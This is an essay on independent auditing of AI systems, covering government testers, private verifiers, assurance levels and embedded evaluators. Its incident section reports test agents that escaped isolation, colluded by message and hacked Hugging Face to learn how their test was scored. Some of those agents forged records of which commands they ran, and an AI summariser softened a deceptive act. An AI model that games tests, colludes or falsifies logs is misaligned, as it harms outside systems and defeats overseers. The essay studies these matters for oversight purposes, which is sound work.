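Some evidence, such as activations and the exact text a model was processing, exists only while the model runs unless the operator saves it. Logs last longer, but the model or the documents it retrieves may have changed by the time an investigator arrives. The right to inspect a system after an incident is therefore of little use if the developer had no duty to keep records.

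An incident in July 2026 shows what such records can add. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

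The messages showed that about 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. From the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues found that most seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they had already found a way to work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which appeared before the investigation, had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. A company trying to prevent a repeat could remove impossible tasks, whereas guarding the answers more closely would not address the main motive that the investigation found.

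The transcripts were not fully reliable evidence, because in about 7% of them an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out better forgeries. Anthropic's experiments with hints showed that written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision.

Access to staff helped the investigators judge the evidence. They learned that OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could have left out agents that exchanged messages without attacking. After they pointed out such gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each, and concluded that they had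 a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor who receives selected records from a developer could do a similar check.

One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they so readily took orders from one another, but the investigators could not follow this up because it was outside the agreed scope. In a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) lists other questions they had to leave out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the break-in went. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

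Wijk and colleagues did not have time to read everything, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out about 5% of the attack. The assistants made mistakes, and one made an attacking agent's deceptive act sound more innocent than it was. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of lying, but doubt that they would have noticed if the assistants had lied.

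No law required OpenAI to give them access, and Platformer described the company's decision as voluntary. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

### Letting auditors in without letting the weights out

Developers can reasonably object that every additional person with access to a model might leak it. A leaked model could help competitors or criminals, and the developer cannot take it back. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can examine the weights without ever having a copy.

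Auditors can work on the developer's premises, using its computers. Nuclear inspectors also work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them. The auditors sign confidentiality agreements, as staff do. Casper and colleagues suggest that staff may be the greater risk to confidentiality, because AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. However, on-site work is slow and expensive. The investigation at OpenAI took three people six days on site and used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models, which the company provided free.

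Another way is a restricted research interface, which runs the auditor's programs on the real model and returns only the results. The auditor could first develop these programs on a stand-in. For example, the bridge vendor might supply a small classifier of the same design, trained on public photographs, with all its weights. The auditor would write and debug a gradient search on the small classifier, then submit the program for the vendor to run on the real one.

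The interface must also limit which results it returns, because some of them reveal the weights. Suppose a unit multiplies two activations by secret weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the products. If the auditor sees that activations of 1 and 2 give 8, and that 3 and 1 give 9, then:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 9

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. A unit with 4,000 inputs would take about 4,000 such results, which a program could collect quickly. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction and suggest a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides. Without an independent decision, a developer could cite security to refuse any test it disliked. Casper and colleagues also note that nobody has yet built an interface as flexible as auditors want and as secure as developers need.

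### Proving which model gave the answer

Both arrangements leave open whether the developer later uses the model that the auditor examined. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list reliable proof of a model's version as an unsolved problem. A zero-knowledge proof could help. It convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For the bridge classifier, it might work as follows:

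1. The vendor publishes a code c = H(W, r), where W is the set of weights, r is a secret random number and H is a one-way function. It must also be infeasible to find different weights that give the same code.
2. The auditor examines the weights on the vendor's premises and checks that they produce c.
3. When the road department later submits a photograph, the vendor returns the label together with a proof that the weights behind c produced it.
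4. The department's software checks the proof, without learning anything else about the weights.

The main burden is computing the proofs, which have to cover every multiplication in the network. The small digit-reading network described earlier needs about 26,000 multiplications per image. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion for each token, almost three million times as many.

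The department could request proofs for a random sample of 300 labels, so that the vendor doesn't have to compute one for every photograph. The vendor would have to return each label before knowing whether the department will check it. If the vendor secretly used another model for 1% of the photographs, the chance that all 300 checks would miss this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Such a proof covers only the calculation the vendor agreed to prove. If a separate program brightens each photograph before the classifier receives it, the proof can be valid even if that program has erased a crack. The auditor would therefore have to include the program in the statement being proved.

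## Governments as auditors

The main argument for making the state the auditor is that governments have powers and information that private auditors lack. OpenAI chose to let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, and it set the limits of their work. Legislators, by contrast, can require a developer to open its files. Intelligence agencies know of threats that they can't describe to a private laboratory, and regulators can fine a company or take a model off the market.

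No government body yet has all three advantages. The American and British offices that test the most capable models need the developers' consent to do so. The European Commission has had much stronger legal powers, but only since 2 August 2026.

| Body | Can it demand access? | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office | Yes, to federal agencies' records | Recommendations and a report to Congress |
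| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | Advice to the developer and the government |
| US National Security Agency, under a 2026 executive order | No | A special status for the model, but no formal veto over its release |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Advice to the developer and ministers |
| European Commission | Yes, to general-purpose models on the EU market | Required changes, fines or withdrawal of the model |

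### The GAO framework

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. In 2021 it published *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, a guide to auditing the governance, data, performance and monitoring of AI systems. For each area, it lists questions to ask and ways to collect evidence.

For the bridge classifier, governance would include who in the road department is responsible for a missed crack. Data would cover where the training photographs came from and whether they show bridges like the county's. Performance would cover tests of the classifier and of the whole inspection process, and monitoring would cover how the department would notice if results got worse. Most of this requires outside-the-box access. The framework contains no method for examining weights, but an auditor with little knowledge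 of machine learning can use much of it.

GAO has applied its AI accountability framework to real systems. In February 2024, it reported on a tool that the Department of Homeland Security used to find personal information in data about cyber threats. Of the 11 practices that GAO selected, the department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which were to document where the tool's data came from and to check that the data were reliable.

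Federal law entitles GAO to agencies' records, and GAO can sue to get them. But it has no general right to enter an AI company that sells to the public, and agencies may decline its recommendations.

### CAISI's agreements and tests

The US government's main tester of commercial AI models is a small office at NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026).

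CAISI tests companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which give an auditor access only for as long as the company wants to take part. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Details of the new agreements later disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as iTnews reports in *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*.

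The office needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

A newer test covers chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests, built it with CAISSI and published it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, chosen by experts and reviewed by people with doctoral-level training. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered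 even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the test measures accuracy on this kind of question fairly precisely. To turn the score into an audit verdict, someone would have to decide how much help with chemistry makes a model too dangerous to release.

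Scale withheld the data so that developers could not train their models on it. NIST does the same with the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform it launched in July 2026. The platform grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). NIST also tested TrojAI's detectors on withheld data. However, withholding data does not prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested.

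Keeping test questions hidden also does little to help testers evaluate agents, which carry out long tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so the tester needs a record of every step. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

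### Whether the administration sidelined CAISI

Industry sources told the *New York Times* in May 2026 that the administration had "sidelined" CAISI. In June, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staffer, went further. It said that CAISI's staff had "reportedly" been under a stop-work order for much of the time since Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, and could not even talk to other agencies.

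Good evidence supports the first claim. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described an office with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the office. The office has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the office's staff to report to it informally.

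An October report in The Information suggests that control had begun to move much earlier. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage CAISI six months before, and the administration now planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

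The stop-work order is much less certain. The essay's account is second-hand, and the Associated Press confirms the firing but reports no such order. If there was one, it did not stop everything, because CAISI announced its three new agreements in May. It also did not last, since in October the office issued guidance on AI incidents with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects government systems, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

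That guidance concerns agents that break out of an operator's controls during training or testing, as OpenAI's did in July. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists ten practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They include confirming that an incident is contained before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. If developers follow this advice, a later investigator would at least learn that an incident had happened, but the practices are voluntary.

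The office still writes guidance and helps build tests, but it no longer reports publicly on how safely particular systems performed, which was the part of its work closest to an audit. Members of Congress began asking about this in August.

### The 2026 executive order and the NSA

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had abandoned an earlier signing on 21 May, saying that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to weaken the United States in its competition with China. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and an unsigned one reportedly made the review compulsory. The final order sets up a voluntary programme:

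1. The NSA, CISA and NIST build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other organisations get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who can use the model early to protect vital services such as banks and hospitals.

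The government's secret knowledge could help most with the second step. The NSA may know of software flaws that nobody has published. If a model finds one of them, it can't have remembered the answer from its training data. A university laboratory would find it hard to set such a test.

The NSA's decision establishes that a model is good at hacking, but it is not an audit verdict, because an auditor would want to know whether the developer's safeguards prevent customers from misusing that ability. The order gives no specifics on safety testing, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* also found no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

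Thirty days is also a short time for difficult questions. A team of five would have about 800 working hours. The auditors in the British sandbagging game had 240 hours for five models and classified only two of them correctly.

The White House finalised the testing framework in early August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had not released the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell whether the agencies could examine weights or only send prompts. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

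A model that does badly faces no formal consequences, since the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times's *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains. But in practice, the Hyperdimensional essay reports, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears within weeks of the order, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The essay calls this a licensing regime in all but name.

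Both accounts may be right. The federal government is a large customer, so a company may think it unwise to refuse its requests even when they have no legal force. The essay complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, so officials would always say no. In audit terms, the consequence existed before the criterion. The August framework may have supplied a criterion, but outsiders cannot check that officials apply a secret criterion equally to every company.

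### The task force under Jay Clayton

On 4 October 2026, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

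The force has no known testing programme. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. It must also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Those powers include the FTC's authority to demand a company's records when it investigates deceptive business practices, which CAISSI lacks.

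Clayton's task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An auditor with that task has a reason to prefer results that let a release go ahead.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Associated Press puts its budget at around $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. Like CAISSI, it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies give it access by agreement, in some cases before release. It can advise them to strengthen a safeguard but cannot order them to.

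One of its published tests measures how far AI agents can get in a cyber attack without human help. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute's researchers built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. They tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and varied how many tokens each could use per attempt.

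With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores are out of date.

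The effect of the token limit matters more to an auditor, because an agent that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, and an attacker with money can buy the extra tokens. The auditor should therefore report the limit, as in any red-team exercise.

### The European Commission's inspection powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Large language models are the main example. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

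The Commission normally starts by requesting documents from the developer. If it still cannot tell whether the developer has complied, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can request access through an online interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Google argued against this kind of access when the EU was drafting the law. Article 92 does not mention weights, though they may well fall under "technical means".

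The Commission can also appoint experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must have suitable technical knowledge and be independent of every AI developer. The Commission can then use skills that its own staff lack, while keeping the legal power and the final decision.

If an evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to give evaluators access to the model is also grounds for a fine.

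These are the strongest audit powers any of the five bodies has over a commercial developer. But they are only months old, and it is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 on any model yet. The threat of inspection may still change what developers record and test. It is unknown whether the Commission's evaluators can find what a developer has missed or hidden.

### Objections to the state as auditor

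Critics of the American arrangements fear capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. Hatheway points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and that the administration considered having executives help design the review of their own models. She notes that drug companies also test their own products, but under rules that a public agency sets. The administration is open about its sympathy for the industry. In the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

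The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which government staff crash into walls before publishing the results and setting national standards. Testers could examine a released chatbot in much the same way, since anyone can buy access to it. Defenders of voluntary testing can argue that testing an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation. This supports voluntary agreements only where the law gives no right of access, and the EU's powers show that a legislature can create one.

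Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is necessary. A published list of hacking tests would help attackers, and developers could train their models on it. This is a reason to hide the tests, but not the results. NIST hid TrojAI's test models and still published the detectors' scores. A government could similarly name the model it tested and report how long the testing lasted, what access it had, and whether the model passed. The EU has a similar problem because the Commission must protect trade secrets and source code.

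The United States is more secretive. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that even the safety measures were secret and that lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions. An unpublished government test requires the same kind of faith, but in the government.

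People who otherwise disagree about regulation worry about political control. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, warned that a government role in choosing early users could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites the case of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk. That label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its director would decide the status of models from a company his own department was fighting in court. However, the NSA continued to work with Anthropic during the dispute.

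Some people think that moving CAISI closer to the president would give it more influence and perhaps more money, which could help an office with $10 million a year. The move would not address critics' fear that officials will alter or soften its findings to suit the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing because the findings are unpublished.

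The same government already has a more independent office, GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president alone. CAISI's director has no comparable protection. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would protect the office's findings only if the law also protected the director and required publication.

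The last objection is that governments examine too few kinds of harm. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, thinks the national-security framing overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The NSA's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that treats job applicants unfairly could go through the whole process without anyone testing it for unfairness. Governments have a reasonable case for starting with security, because they know things about it that private auditors do not. Many other bodies could run black-box tests of error rates by group, which need no classified knowledge. The narrow scope becomes a problem when officials or the public mistake a security review for a general certificate of safety.

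The road department would get little from any of these programmes. Its classifier is neither a general-purpose model nor a hacking threat, so CAISI, the NSA and the British institute would have no reason to test it, and the Commission's powers under Article 92 would not cover it even in Europe. GAO's framework would give the department a good list of questions, but the department would have to hire someone to check the answers.

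## Private auditors and their independence

The road department could hire a private firm to check the vendor's answers. More often, the company being audited hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to soften its findings.

An auditor is independent of a company to the extent that the company cannot shape or suppress the findings. This depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who decides what the auditor may see, and who can stop publication. Suppose the bridge vendor hires an audit firm. The vendor could choose a firm known for lenient reports and drop it after a harsh one. It could also withhold its photographs of wet steel, or use a confidentiality clause to keep the report from being published.

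Auditors who work for free have no fee to lose, but they can still lose access to the company they audit. Evaluators tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

A company's choice of auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose any competent auditor would wrongly pass a bad classifier 10% of the time. If a company quietly commissions three audits and publishes only the best, its chance of an undeserved pass rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, assuming the auditors make their mistakes independently. No single auditor could notice this, but a rule requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would expose it.

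### Licensed verification organisations

One proposal is for governments to license private auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a version in 2023. Fathom, a policy non-profit, introduced another in June 2025 and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, a critic of the idea, summarises it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*:

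1. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes.
2. It licenses IVOs to check whether developers meet them.
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of the IVOs, and in return gains protection from some kinds of legal liability.
4. An IVO that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, thinks this design would separate political questions from factual ones, with elected officials deciding how much harm is tolerable and specialists working out how to measure it. The strongest argument for the design is probably speed. A legislature can't rewrite its test methods whenever a developer releases a new model, but competing verifiers could, and the better ones might win more clients.

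Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price, so one that does more than the minimum will lose business. He also points out that Hadfield and Clark's version would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties, while Fathom's verifier can do little except withhold its certificate and so lose a paying client.

Freedman shares some of this worry. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He and Scholl mainly disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence would prevent it.

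Simple arithmetic shows what that threat requires. Let g be the yearly fees that a verifier keeps by being lenient, L the value of its licence, and q the chance in any year that the government catches it and revokes the licence. Leniency pays if:

g > q × L

Suppose g is $1 million and L is $20 million. Leniency is then profitable if q is below 5%. If the government learns of bad audits only from disasters, and there is a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year, the expected loss is $200,000 and leniency is profitable. A licence would therefore deter a verifier much better if the government also inspected its work before anything went wrong.

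### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are Scholl's main precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined many home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Most investors could not examine thousands of loans, so they relied on ratings from government-recognised agencies. The top rating, AAA, meant a security was as safe as such an investment could be.

The banks that created the mortgage securities chose the rating agencies and paid them. If an analyst thought a security did not deserve AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

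In the inequality above, g was large and q was small. An agency that refused to go along would have lost market share immediately. Scholl dates the penalties for poor ratings to about a decade later, and they never threatened an agency's survival.

The comparison with rating agencies is imperfect, and in some ways AI looks worse. Rating agencies had many securities to rate, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so losing one client could hurt a verifier badly. Scholl also doubts that customers would demand strict audits. People who buy a building want a strict fire code because a fire could harm them, but a company that buys AI may not bear the harm its system does to others. It might see a lightly audited model as one with fewer restrictions.

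Defenders of private auditing can point to financial audits, where companies also pay their auditors, yet investors, lenders and business partners use the results every day. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States tightened this system by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them. Scholl answers that the punishments can be trivial. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm, because so few would remain.

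The ratings failure is therefore good evidence against letting companies choose and pay their auditors when nobody inspects the audits, but weaker evidence against private auditing in general.

### Four levels of assurance

An independent auditor may not have looked closely. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that every audit of a leading developer should state one of four AI Assurance Levels. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

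| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs |
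| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being audited is the one in use. Level 3 requires independent evidence for every important safety claim. Level 4 should give a reliable answer even if the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think countries might need level 4 to verify a treaty on AI.

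They recommend level 1 for all leading developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Independence requirements get stricter with each level. A level 1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, staff who move between the auditor and the company must observe a cooling-off period, and the auditor must have income from other clients. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

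The rule about other clients is hard to follow in such a small industry. In other fields, regulators have often treated a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six developers, all paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also audit companies outside the leading group.

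They also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single product, since an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the public ChatGPT's setup. An auditor who tested only the public product could have given it a good report and missed the danger.

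Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that audit AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have expertise, but they also have an interest in a larger market for audits. The proposal's levels would still be useful to a sceptical reader, because an auditor who reports "level 1" admits how much the company could have hidden.

### What the law requires

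In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on private AI auditors. SB 813 establishes standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Their report was due in November.

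SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits of AI developers from 2028. A yearly audit may suit matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues recommend separate reviews after major releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of behaviour that can change within days.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would make testing a federal requirement and give IVOs a central role in it. Freedman told CNBC that Fathom had helped draft the language. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision.

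The White House accord that leading developers signed on 29 September is much weaker. The one-page document encourages each company to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the company can choose which one. The accord has no legal force, although Donald Trump called it "morally binding".

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a duty. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They promise to have independent outside evaluators test any model that poses large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is at least about as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators test for the risks the code covers, but each developer sets its own criteria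 for acceptable risk.

People who want stronger audits disagree about how much the law can achieve. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. The best evidence so far comes from New York City.

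### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its rule on bias audits of hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must obtain an audit, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

In a 2024 study of compliance, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13.

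The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer without a report might use no such tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

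In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants may never learn that a program rejected them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law.

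Another weakness is that the law specifies how auditors must calculate the ratios between groups but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, unless another law forbids it. A company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit from publishing a low ratio has a reason to decide that it is exempt. AI safety laws could have the same result if developers decide for themselves which models are dangerous enough to audit.

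### Anthropic and Accenture

While legislators worked on these schemes, developers began making their own arrangements. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access".

An embedded evaluator can observe things that the auditor of a finished model cannot. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who follow a model through training, talk to staff and watch how the company makes decisions. At the bridge vendor, for example, an embedded evaluator might hear an engineer mention in passing that nobody had tested the classifier on wet steel.

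Anthropic announced on 18 September that the consulting company Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models, their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years.

Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly. The two companies already had a commercial relationship. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group that sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and they planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025).

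On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators should be like. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions. A leading AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. Given the joint business group, it is hard to see how Accenture meets the condition about other business.

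Accenture easily passes the test that accountants use. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so it could afford to lose the evaluation contract. But a harsh report might hurt its sales of Claude services to other clients, and a limit on audit fees does not cover those sales.

Anthropic defends direct payment on the grounds that the work is urgent, and says that funding should eventually come from a pool or from governments. It also plans to use other evaluators, and the deal is not exclusive on either side, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. If several evaluators with different funding examined the same models, readers could compare their reports. That would help most if all the evaluators had the same access, which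 researchers also asked for in what appears to be the same letter.

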